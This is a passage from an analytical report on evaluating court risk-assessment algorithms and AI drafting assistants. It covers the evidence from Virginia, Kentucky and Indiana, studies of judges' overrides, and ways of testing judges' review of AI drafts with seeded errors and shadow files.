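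The share of people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5, so a fall of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. If judges had been jailing riskier people for longer and safer people for less time, crime should have fallen even with the same total amount of punishment. Between 12 and 16 percent of nonviolent offenders had a new conviction within three years, so a cut of a quarter, like the largest that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for bail in New York, would have been 3 or 4 points.

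Weak prediction is part of the explanation. The score's AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with many more inputs, but its AUC was only 0.591. They consider Virginia's score sound for its purpose, because it covers a narrow group of fairly similar offenders, who are hard to tell apart. This is a fair defence of the score's designers, but it also means that the score provided little new information.

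### Young defendants and Black defendants

The score was also designed for a different aim than the judges had. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more earlier terms in adult jail or prison added only 9. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Judges gave sentences nearly a quarter shorter to defendants under 23 than to older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence.

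Even so, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants' after the score was introduced. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rise would have been about 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have mistaken this kind of leniency toward the young for bad prediction. This is another example of the omitted payoff problem, and it means a score that relies heavily on age will fall short of expectations wherever judges don't want to lock up 19-year-olds.

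Judges' departures from the score disadvantaged Black defendants, who received sentences about 12 percent longer than other defendants did when the score, the recommended sentence and the judge were held constant. Some of this gap may have causes other than bias, because the records don't contain everything a judge hears, but unrecorded differences between the groups would have to be large and consistent to explain all of it.

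It is less clear whether the score widened the racial gap in sentences. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to receive a low-risk rating than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence, partly because the score counted employment and marriage. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the sentencing gap statewide, but they could not rule out an increase of up to 12 percent. Among the half of judges who responded most to the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. Those judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways, but a court that persuades its judges to rely more on a score should check for the same effect.

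### Where the versions differ

The 2019 working paper reports a statistically significant rise in reoffending of about 1 percentage point. The published version estimates a rise of 0.8 points, which could be due to chance, partly because its main sample covers four years instead of five. When counted from each person's release instead of from sentencing, new convictions rose by 1.6 points, which chance does not easily explain, but new charges did not clearly rise. None of these estimates is evidence that the score reduced crime.

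The versions also differ on race. The abstract of another 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges were more likely to follow a recommendation of leniency for white defendants than for Black ones. The December 2019 working paper found no significant racial difference among defendants with such a recommendation. It did find a significant difference among those without one, whom judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert if they were Black. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention race.

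That abstract gives more attention to what the score would have achieved if judges had followed it strictly. In the appendix's simulations, incarceration would have fallen by 19 percentage points if every low-risk person had avoided jail, and by 7 points if those facing prison had spent 12 months in jail instead. The score could therefore have met the legislature's aim of reducing incarceration, at the expense of young defendants, but only if judges had given up much of their discretion.

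Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the upper end of the recommended sentencing range, by as much as 300 percent. Yet the 2019 working paper estimates that sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after the state introduced the score. That analysis left out people convicted of sexual assault, because the state had changed how it calculated their recommended sentences at the same time. Stevenson and Doleac's *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* reports that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply. Someone who read only the working paper might have concluded that the score made judges more lenient with sex offenders in general.

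### Kentucky's bail law and the fear of blame

Kentucky had used some form of pretrial risk score since the 1970s, but judges did not consult it consistently. From June 2011, a new law required them to consider it. The law also made release without a secured money bond the default for defendants with a low or moderate score, though judges could still decide otherwise.

Judges often departed from the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed them. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent. The typical judge released only 37 percent of these defendants without money bail, and some judges almost never did.

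The law changed the terms of release more than it changed how many people were released. A 2018 study by Stevenson, described by The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. The effect on release was probably smaller because many of these people would previously have paid bail and gone home anyway. An evaluation that counted only bail terms would have made the law look about three times as effective as one that counted people leaving jail.

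The law made the score compulsory and attached a recommendation to it on the same day, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates them using the fact that judges could already see the risk level before June 2011. Only defendants with low or moderate scores gained a lenient recommendation. In a difference-in-differences comparison with high-scoring defendants, lenient bail decisions for this group rose by about 50 percent.

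Albright also compared people just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Other things already changed at that line before the law, so a simple comparison after the law would not have isolated the recommendation's effect. Albright therefore subtracted the old jump from the new one. For example, if people just below the line had been 4 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail before the law and 16 points more likely afterwards, the recommendation's effect would be 12 points. In the real data, the recommendation increased lenient bail by about 40 percent.

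Some judges had probably ignored the risk level until the law required them to use it, which would inflate both estimates. Albright measured this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jumps there before and after the law suggest that judges were already using the level in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent near the line between moderate and high risk.

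Judges gained no new prediction from a recommendation based on a risk level they could already see, so why would it change their decisions? Albright's answer is that it changes who takes the blame. In a simplified version of the argument, a judge demands money bail when

*p* × *c* > *d*,

where *p* is the chance that the defendant will get into trouble, *c* is the cost to the judge of a release that goes wrong, and *d* is the cost of holding someone needlessly. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *c* is 10 and *d* is 1.5. The left side is 2, so the judge demands money. If an official recommendation to release lets her share the blame and *c* falls to 7, the left side becomes 1.4 and she releases the same man, though she thinks him exactly as risky as before.

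Albright also found a rise of about 15 percentage points in lenient bail for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about these people from a risk score. This is good evidence that recommendations do more than inform, but it doesn't prove that concern about blame is the reason. The legislature had declared leniency the default, and some judges may have complied because they thought the legislature wanted them to or because following a default is quicker.

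Judges can also use scores to justify punitive decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, describes them as citing scores selectively in pretrial hearings for this purpose. An evaluator who studies only the cases with lenient recommendations would miss this use.

### Matched groups

When a court scores some defendants but not others, researchers can match each scored person with a similar unscored one. Suppose judges release 70 of 100 people with a score and 60 of 100 matched people without one. The 10-point gap measures the score's effect only if the two groups are alike in everything else that affects release, including things nobody recorded.

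Perhaps 20 of the unscored people had no score because they refused to be interviewed, and the judge released only 4 of them. That would mean she released 56 of the other 80, or 70 percent, the same rate as in the scored group. The refusals would then account for the entire gap. Matching on age and charge would not have revealed this, because the data didn't record refusals.

Lowder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of pretrial risk assessments on release decisions and misconduct outcomes*, used this method for a one-year pilot at several sites in Indiana. They matched 2,631 defendants who had a risk assessment with two unassessed groups, 1,580 defendants from the same year and 3,185 from the year before. The same-year group faced the same laws, but there may have been a reason why nobody assessed them. This problem doesn't affect the earlier group, who could not have had an assessment,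 though other things may have changed since then. Because the two groups have different weaknesses, a result that appears in both comparisons is harder to dismiss.

Defendants with an assessment were more likely to be released without money bail. They were also slightly more likely to be rearrested, but no more likely to miss court. The extra rearrests may have happened only because more people were free for longer.

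Lowder and colleagues also report that release rates were higher and time in jail shorter when decisions followed the structured guidelines. This is weaker evidence, because judges chose when to follow the guidelines. The cases in which a judge accepts advice to release someone are likely to be easier to begin with.

A more favourable account of Virginia's score has the same flaw. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study by Yi-Jen Ho, a management scientist, of more than 50,000 convictions. When judges followed the score's recommendation of an alternative to jail, about 14 percent of offenders reoffended. When judges jailed offenders despite that recommendation, almost 26 percent did. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending. But judges may have jailed the people whose files worried them, and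 who would have reoffended more often under either sentence.

The cut-off provides a fairer test, since people just above and just below it are alike. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just above it, who were more likely to be jailed, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. An estimate that large is hard to believe, because being above the cut-off raised the jail rate by only 6 points and the results for new convictions were not significant. Still, the estimate is in the opposite direction from Ho's comparison.

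Ho also found that a recommendation raised the chance of avoiding incarceration by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no net change, because a recommendation can help the people who get it while judges become stricter with those who don't.

### Pooling the studies

In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies of risk instruments, covering about 1.4 million adolescents and adults. They report odds ratios, which divide the odds of an event with the instrument by the odds without it. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio below 1 means the event was less common with the instrument.

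For detention and other restrictive placements, the pooled odds ratio was 0.63. If a court had been detaining 40 percent of people, the odds of detention would be 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.63 gives 0.42, which corresponds to detaining about 30 percent. For reoffending, the odds ratio was 0.85, which would turn a rate of 20 percent into about 17.5 percent.

Both results stopped being statistically significant when Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies with a high risk of bias. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove an error that many studies share. Courts often adopt a score because they have already decided to jail fewer people, and in simple before-and-after studies the effects of that decision will tend to look like effects of the score. The pooled figures are therefore more likely to overstate the benefits of scores than to understate them.

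Later research is not much more encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed work up to 2025 and concluded that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The randomised trial in Dane County also found no effect on crime or jail days. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, and the review mainly covers studies published in English, so the review offers little evidence about courts in China or Brazil.

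### How long an effect lasts

Virginia's judges responded most to the score when it was new. Stevenson and Doleac measured the jump in sentences at the cut-off in overlapping two-year periods. The jump was largest in the first period, from mid-2002 to mid-2004, and was already smaller in the period starting a year later. In most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk people whom judges diverted also gradually fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017.

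The state had raised the cut-off by three points in July 2004, which added somewhat riskier people to the recommended group and could account for a little of the decline. But the change affected few defendants, and the decline continued for more than a decade. Judges may have considered the score at first because of the training and the novelty, or they may have tried it and found it of little use. The sentencing data can't distinguish between these explanations, though a court would respond to the first with more training and to the second with a better score or none.

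Kentucky's judges also "were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. By early 2016, more than half of the rise in release without bail had disappeared. The overall release rate had fallen below its level before the law within a couple of years. An evaluation would have reported a modest success in the first year but none a few years later. Albright's estimates use cases from 2011 to 2013, so the 30 to 40 percent rise describes a period when the recommendations were new. The Indiana pilot ran for only a year, so it can't show whether its effects lasted.

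Before-and-after comparisons become less reliable over a longer follow-up, because new laws, new judges or changes in crime have more time to affect the results. Kentucky's release rate might have fallen after 2012 even if judges had kept following the recommendations as closely as they did at first. The cut-off design has less of this problem because it compares people sentenced in the same period under the same laws. Virginia's evidence of fading is therefore stronger than Kentucky's, although the later estimates are imprecise.

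How long researchers track each defendant also matters. In Virginia, the estimated effect on new felony convictions was a decrease of 0.2 percentage points after six months and an increase of 1.3 points after seven years. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, but a court that stopped counting at six months would have seen only the more favorable one.

A court that can't randomise can still prepare for a better comparison. Virginia had no scores for people sentenced before 2002, so Stevenson and Doleac had to reconstruct them from partial records. To avoid this, a court's staff could calculate scores for a year before judges see any, which would show how judges treat the same kinds of people without them. The court could also avoid starting the tool in the same month as another reform, or introduce it in a few courthouses at a time so that those still waiting serve as a comparison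 group. Once the tool is in use, the court should repeat the cut-off analysis every year or two for as long as judges use the score.

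## Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

Judges in Virginia, Kentucky and Dane County departed from the score's recommendation in a large share of cases. An override can correct a mistake in the score or replace a fair prediction with a worse one, and counting overrides can't show which happened. To find out, a court needs a record of every decision, including those that matched the recommendation.

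### What an override record contains

Suppose the sheet recommends cash bail for the 24-year-old accused of stealing a car, and the judge releases him on a signature bond. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What the court can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| System's output and version | Cash bail, missed-court score 4, 2026 formula | Whether overrides rose because judges changed or because the formula did |
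| Whether and when the judge saw it | Opened ten minutes before the hearing | Whether the decision was an override at all |
| Provisional view | Signature bond, 20 percent risk | Whether the advice changed the judge's mind |
| Final decision | Signature bond with phone check-ins | Which part of the advice the judge rejected |
| Stated reason | Last year's missed date was a clerk's mistake | Whether overrides made for that reason turn out well |
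| Later outcome | Came to every hearing, no new arrest | Whether the release went wrong |

In Dane County, the commissioner's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of the hearings in which he never saw it. A court that stored only recommendations and decisions would count these as overrides. The version of the formula also matters, because changing it can create overrides even if a judge's decisions stay the same. When Virginia raised its cut-off in 2004, a judge who kept jailing the same people would have departed from more recommendations.

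Courts are least likely to have the provisional view, because the judge has to write it down before she sees the advice. Without it, a decision that matches the recommendation is hard to interpret. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out that a judge may treat a recommendation as a default that is costly to depart from, so she may follow it while disagreeing with it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, measure the influence of advice on a risk estimate as

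influence = (final − provisional) / (advice − provisional).

If a judge first puts the risk at 20 percent, sees a score of 50 percent and settles on 35, she has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the score, so its influence is 0.5. If she started at 35 and stayed there, its influence is 0. The score and the final estimate are the same in both cases, so a court needs the judge's first estimate to tell them apart. Asking for a first estimate in every hearing may be too much where hearings last a few minutes, but a court could ask in a random sample.

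### Judges and the algorithm at equal release rates

The most detailed study of judges' overrides is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which uses bail records from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020, all under one version of the city's algorithm. They found that about 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and about 10 percent did better. The shares are the same in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

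Each judge received a report with scores from 1 to 6 for missed court dates and new crime. The algorithm recommended detention for people with a new-crime score of 6, about 16 percent of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

The report also contained facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address, details of the charges and any aggravating factors a pretrial officer had noted. Judges generally decided from the report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew. They could also see when the officer had advised departing from the algorithm, as happened in 31 percent of the cases in which a judge detained someone the algorithm would have released. A court should record such advice too, since the officer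 may have suggested the override.

A judge can override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than it does, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 75 of 100 people, and 12 of them miss court or are rearrested, a misconduct rate of 16 percent. The researchers move the algorithm's cut-off until it would also release 75 people, those with the lowest scores. If 10 of these would get into trouble, the algorithm's rate is 13.3 percent. The measure of the judge's overrides is

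Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the same release rate),

which here is 2.7 percentage points. A positive number means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have. A judge who was simply stricter than the algorithm, but ranked people as it did, would score zero.

The selective labels problem also arises here, because judges jailed some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. The researchers solve it by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges within each shift. They take everyone who scored below a given cut-off, plot each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released, and fit a line. At a release rate of 100 percent, no outcomes would be missing, so the line's height there estimates the misconduct rate of the whole group. Many judges released nearly everyone with low scores, so the line doesn't have to extend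 far beyond the data.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stayed between 76 and 98 percent when the researchers changed the shape of the line, dropped the adjustment for shifts or counted only one kind of misconduct. These shares are estimates for the whole group, and the researchers could not reliably say how each judge performed. Skill persisted, though, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

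Angelova and colleagues also report that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This finding is much less secure, since the share falls to 41 percent without the adjustment for shifts and to 20 percent when only missed court dates count as misconduct. It also depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would get into trouble if released, compared with 15.9 percent of those whom judges did release. Releasing everyone would therefore lower the misconduct rate among those released but raise the number of incidents from about 13 to 15 per 100 arrests. These figures imply that only about 9 percent of the detainees would have got into trouble if released, but given the margin of error on the 14.7 percent, the share could be as high as about 20 percent.

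The results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the PSA alone did no better than the commissioner. But the PSA was also stricter than he was, so that comparison didn't separate strictness from skill at ranking defendants. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more mistakes because its cut-off is too strict.

A randomised trial can provide evidence about overrides even in a court with only one or two judges, which is too few to fit a line across judges. Among people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted those who got a signature bond and then avoided misconduct as correct departures from the recommendation. The commissioner would have made some of these decisions without seeing the PSA, so they compared the share of such decisions when he saw it with the share when he didn't. They found no clear difference,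 and so no evidence that he knew when to override.

### What separated the better judges

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those with at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the algorithm and the rest, whom they call high-skill. The high-skill group handled 21 percent of the cases and probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. On average, the high-skill judges' overrides lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points, while the other judges' overrides raised it by 3.5.

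The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its formula in much the same way. They differed in how they used some of the other facts in the report. The table gives the change in the chance of release, in percentage points, for people with the same score and otherwise similar records:

| Fact in the report | High-skill judges | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 | −9.1 |
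| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 |
| Violent charge involving an adult victim | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Aggravating factor | −0.5 | +2.3 |

According to the researchers, an out-of-state address and a missing telephone number were poor predictors of risk, while violent charges and aggravating factors did predict misconduct. So the weaker judges reacted too strongly to the first two and too little to the others. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers compared 21 facts and the groups differed significantly on three, when chance alone would produce about one. The telephone number was not among the three.

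The high-skill judges may also have done better because of the release conditions they set. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, while the others relied more on cash bail. If supervision and treatment reduced misconduct, some of these judges' apparent skill in choosing whom to release came from their choice of conditions.

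### Checking the reasons judges give

A judge who writes "no local ties" beside an override may be reporting what persuaded her or finding an acceptable explanation for a decision she had already made. The research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review gives grounds for doubting judges' explanations. Judges setting bail said they weighed many factors but appeared to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In another bail study, a two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. US federal courts deciding whether a trademark confuses consumers cite tests of up to 13 factors but seem to use two.

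Judges are unlikely to report some influences on their decisions when a form asks for their reasons. Angelova and colleagues found that after a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, release rates for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts, then returned to normal. The fall was concentrated among the weaker judges. Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

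Judges' stated reasons are still somewhat informative. In a survey of 28 of the city's judges, the less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic facts such as race, while the more skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay. These answers broadly fit how the two groups used cash bail and treatment.

One way a court can test a judge's stated reason is to check whether she applies it consistently. Suppose she cites an out-of-state address in 40 decisions to detain. If she released 60 other people with out-of-state addresses and similar scores, the address can't be the whole explanation.

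The court then checks whether the fact predicts trouble. It should use people released by the most lenient judges, because the judge herself may have released only those out-of-state defendants who reassured her in some other way. If 150 of 1,000 released people with out-of-state addresses get into trouble, and 140 of 1,000 released local people with the same scores do, the address is a poor reason to detain anyone. Reasons for leniency are easier to test, because the court can see what happened after people were released for those reasons.

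### Adding factors and giving feedback

If good judges override the score because of a fact that predicts misconduct, the instrument's designers can add that fact to the formula and test the new version on cases not used to build it. Angelova and colleagues recommend this, and aggravating factors are an obvious candidate. But the gain may be small. The researchers modeled the high-skill judges' decisions using the facts they had coded from the report, and the model accounted for almost none of those judges' 1.5-point advantage, which came mostly from something not in the data.

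Some facts should appear in the report without counting toward the score. The city's report contained nothing about a defendant's finances, so a judge setting cash bail had to guess what he could pay. Including his income would help the judge set a realistic sum, but counting it toward the score would treat poverty as a sign of danger, which is much more objectionable.

Angelova and colleagues also suggest regular feedback to judges about released defendants who got into trouble. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that lay people predicted reoffending considerably better in an experiment that gave them immediate feedback than in studies that did not. Bail judges would have to wait months for feedback. Feedback only about failures could also do harm, since the weaker judges already became stricter after hearing about one bad release. For example, a judge who detained 30 people because they had no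 telephone should also learn how many similar people came back to court after other judges released them.

### Showing advice only where it helps

If judges predict better than the algorithm in some cases and worse in others, a system could show the algorithm's advice only where judges predict worse. Noti and Chen tested this idea on data from 250 people, who had each predicted how likely 25 defendants were to break the terms of their release. Courts had released all of the defendants, so the researchers knew the outcomes. The algorithm's estimate was closer to the outcome than the person's in a third of the 6,250 predictions. The researchers trained a second model to recognise those cases from the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's prediction.

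They then recruited 1,096 online workers. Each worker made predictions for 50 defendants, giving a provisional estimate before seeing any advice. The score for each prediction is 1 minus the squared error. For example, predicting a 30 percent risk for a defendant who breaks the terms gives an error of 0.7 and a score of 0.51.

| When the worker saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
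| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The second model showed the advice in 37 percent of cases, and its decisions to show or withhold it were right 74 percent of the time. The last row is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance.

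Selective advice was better than constant advice, but it led to more false negatives as well as fewer false positives. With a predicted risk above 30 percent counted as "high risk", the false positive rate fell from 38 to 23 percent and the false negative rate rose from 42 to 51 percent. Among 1,000 defendants of whom a third would break the terms, that is about 101 fewer false positives and 32 more false negatives. On these figures, selective advice is better only if a false positive is at least about 0.3 times as bad as a false negative (*ℓ* above about 0.3).

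Workers also responded more strongly to advice when they saw less of it, with an average influence of 0.81 for selective advice and 0.32 for constant advice. Those who always saw the algorithm's estimates began to imitate them. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and these workers almost stopped predicting zero, even though such predictions had been more accurate than average. Workers with selective advice continued to predict zero.

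Noti and Chen caution that online workers are not judges. A court would also have trouble training the second model, because it can't observe what the people it detained would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues derived a rule for when to show the PSA that avoids this difficulty because it comes from a randomised trial. The rule also needs no provisional view, but its estimated benefit was small.

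Later work suggests that the best rule for when to show AI advice depends on the user. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes tailoring the rule to each decision-maker, including how likely that person is to accept the advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proves that the best policy is to show information when it is expected to reduce human error by more than a threshold amount. Its two user studies found that such a policy can work better than letting people choose when to see the information, though the advantage varied by task.

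Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld advice on two of the decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two. On those, people who considered themselves experts accepted the advice 53 percent of the time if the AI had withheld advice earlier and 38 percent if it had not. Among the others, acceptance was 68 percent if the AI had withheld advice and 73 percent if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges probably resemble the self-rated experts, so withholding some advice might make them more receptive to the rest. But all the advice in the experiment was sound, and greater receptiveness would do harm when the score is wrong.

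Selective advice also raises an objection particular to courts. A defence lawyer whose client has a low score will want the judge to see it, even if the system predicts that the judge will release the client anyway. A court could address this by giving both lawyers the score in every case, but they would then often tell the judge.

### Edits to a draft

These methods are poorly suited to draft orders. Angelova and colleagues could compare judges with an algorithm because each decision was a yes or a no, the algorithm's cut-off was adjustable and the court recorded misconduct. A draft order has no such cut-off and no outcome as easy to count as misconduct. A judge who edits a draft has also often neither followed nor overridden it.

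The simplest measure of edits, the translation edit rate, comes from machine translation. It counts the words that an editor inserts, deletes, replaces or moves, and divides the total by the length of the finished text. The rate is easy to calculate but can be a very poor guide to how much the edits matter in a ruling. Changing "granted" to "denied" in a 2,000-word draft reverses who wins, but the edit rate is only 0.05 percent. Polishing 600 words of correct prose in the same draft gives a rate of about 30 percent and may change nothing of legal importance.

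A more useful measure would sort edits by whether they change the result, the reasons, the authorities cited, the facts or only the wording. A language model could sort them first, and lawyers could check a sample. The court could then report, for example, that judges changed the result in 2 percent of drafts and removed or replaced a cited case in 15 percent.

Even this measure fails if the court saves only the last draft. Suppose the assistant drafts an order granting a motion, and the judge asks for a new draft denying it, which she signs unchanged. The last draft and the ruling are identical, so the edit rate is zero, although she rejected the assistant's original result. The court therefore needs to save her prompts, every draft, the model's version and the signed ruling. It would also help if, before asking for a draft, she noted the result she had in mind, which would serve the same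 purpose as a provisional risk estimate.

A court can test whether a judge's edits improve AI-drafted rulings by giving lawyers the relevant papers and pairs of passages, one from the draft and one from the signed ruling, without saying which is which. If the lawyers prefer the judge's version in 70 of 100 pairs where she changed the substance, her edits are probably helping. The lawyers should also check a sample of passages she left alone, because a record of edits doesn't show the mistakes she missed.

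## Testing whether a judge's review is real

Courts that adopt an AI assistant usually rely on the judge to check its output. One of the 12 UK judges in the focus groups for *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* said that judges "have to check everything that goes out in their name". A record of overrides and edits shows how often a judge changes the output, but not whether she is checking it.

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 draft orders, 50 of which contain a serious error. Judge A rejects 40 of the flawed drafts and 10 sound ones. Judge B rejects 50 drafts at random, which will include two or three flawed ones. Both judges reject 5 percent of the drafts, but A catches 80 percent of the errors and B catches about 5 percent.

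### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which comes from radar and psychology, separately measures a person's ability to tell two things apart and her readiness to object. It starts with the hit rate, which is the share of flawed drafts that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound drafts that she rejects.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
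|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40 of 50, or 80% | 10 of 950, or 1.1% | 3.15 |
| Judge B | about 5% | about 5% | 0 |

The theory assumes that every draft arouses some level of suspicion in the judge. Flawed drafts arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and in each group the levels follow a bell curve of the same width. The judge objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations:

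*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. For Judge A, *d′* is 0.84 − (−2.31) = 3.15. For Judge B, both terms are −1.64, so *d′* is 0, as it is for anyone who objects regardless of what the draft contains.

The threshold can move while sensitivity stays the same. If Judge A starts to reject anything that looks slightly odd, she might catch 95 percent of the flawed drafts, but at a *d′* of 3.15 she would also reject about 63 of the 950 sound ones. Her override rate would rise from 5 to 11 percent, although she had become no better at telling good drafts from bad. Because a missed error and a needless rewrite have different consequences, a court should look at the share of flawed drafts she catches and the share of sound drafts she rejects, as well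 as *d′*.

To calculate any of these figures, the court has to know which drafts are flawed.

### Seeded errors

The most direct way to test a judge's review is for the court to put known mistakes, called seeded errors, into the system's output and see whether she catches them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The share of seeded errors that the judge removes is her hit rate for errors of that kind. Her changes to unseeded drafts give her false-alarm rate, if experts confirm that those drafts were sound.

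To show with 95 percent confidence that a judge misses fewer than 5 percent of errors, a court must test her on at least 59 seeded errors, and she must catch all 59. A judge who misses 5 percent of errors has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching all *n* seeded errors, which is 5.1 percent for 58 errors and 4.8 percent for 59. If she misses one, the court needs 93 errors in total, and if she misses two, 124. A judge who catches ten out of ten could still have a miss rate as high as 26 percent. Even a judge who misses only 1 percent of errors has a 45 percent chance of missing at least one of the 59.

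A court could spread the 59 errors over 59 judges, but it would then learn about the average judge and nothing reliable about any one of them.

The result depends on which errors the court plants. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an analysis of when lawyers can rely on AI, distinguishes errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation or a misstated holding, from errors of omission, such as leaving out a controlling case. A reader can check errors of commission against a legal database, but can find an omission only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to it. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also found misleading summaries harder to detect than false citations. If a court plants only invented cases, a clerk with a citation checker can catch them all, and the court won't learn whether the clerk would notice a misleading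 summary or a missing case.

A court can easily plant an omission by deleting a leading case from the draft. *From Process to Evidence* argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal such gaps, even in principle. That claim is too strong for a contested motion, where the judge also has the briefs and the losing side will usually have cited the missing case, but it is about right for an uncontested debt claim, where nobody has filed a reply.

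*From Process to Evidence* also objects that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents, because each is a single piece of writing and not a sample from a known set. This is a good reason not to certify one draft on the basis of others. But seeding measures how well the reviewer catches errors, and the court draws those errors from a list it wrote, so the court can generalise the results to errors like those on the list.

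Judges can game the test by learning what seeded errors look like. If the court always changes a date or a case name, they will check dates and case names. Seeding can also make judges check more carefully. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. The survey doesn't prove that finding fabrications makes people check more, because the students reported their own habits and those who check more will also find more fabrications. If it does have that effect, seeding is useful training, but a judge's hit rate will be higher during the test than a year after it ends.

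The frequency of planted errors matters for the same reason. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that AI summaries in clinical records contained invented material in 1.47 percent of cases and omissions in 3.45 percent, rates low enough for a reader to stop expecting errors. If a court plants an error in every fifth draft, the judges it tests will have good reason to be alert.

### Live cases and shadow files

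Suppose the court's software adds a false precedent to a draft order that evicts a tenant, and the judge misses it. Someone has to stop the order before it takes effect. If no one does, the court will have put a false statement of law into a judgment that takes away the tenant's home. Even removing the precedent at the last moment may not undo the harm, since the judge may have relied partly on it in ruling against the tenant.

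Researchers could defend random assignment in Dane County by saying that nobody knew whether the score made defendants better off. They couldn't defend planting errors that way, because a planted error is known to make a draft worse. The parties could fairly demand to be told about it, and judges could object that administrators who secretly put errors in their working papers are interfering with their independence. A court could plant only harmless errors, such as a wrong page number, but that wouldn't show whether judges catch serious ones.

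The usual alternative is a shadow file, a copy of a closed case that a judge reviews as if it were live. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, did something close to this when he had an AI tool draft findings for a case only after releasing his own 130-page findings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. A court could add errors to such a draft and give it to a second judge to review, and any errors she missed wouldn't affect anyone's rights.

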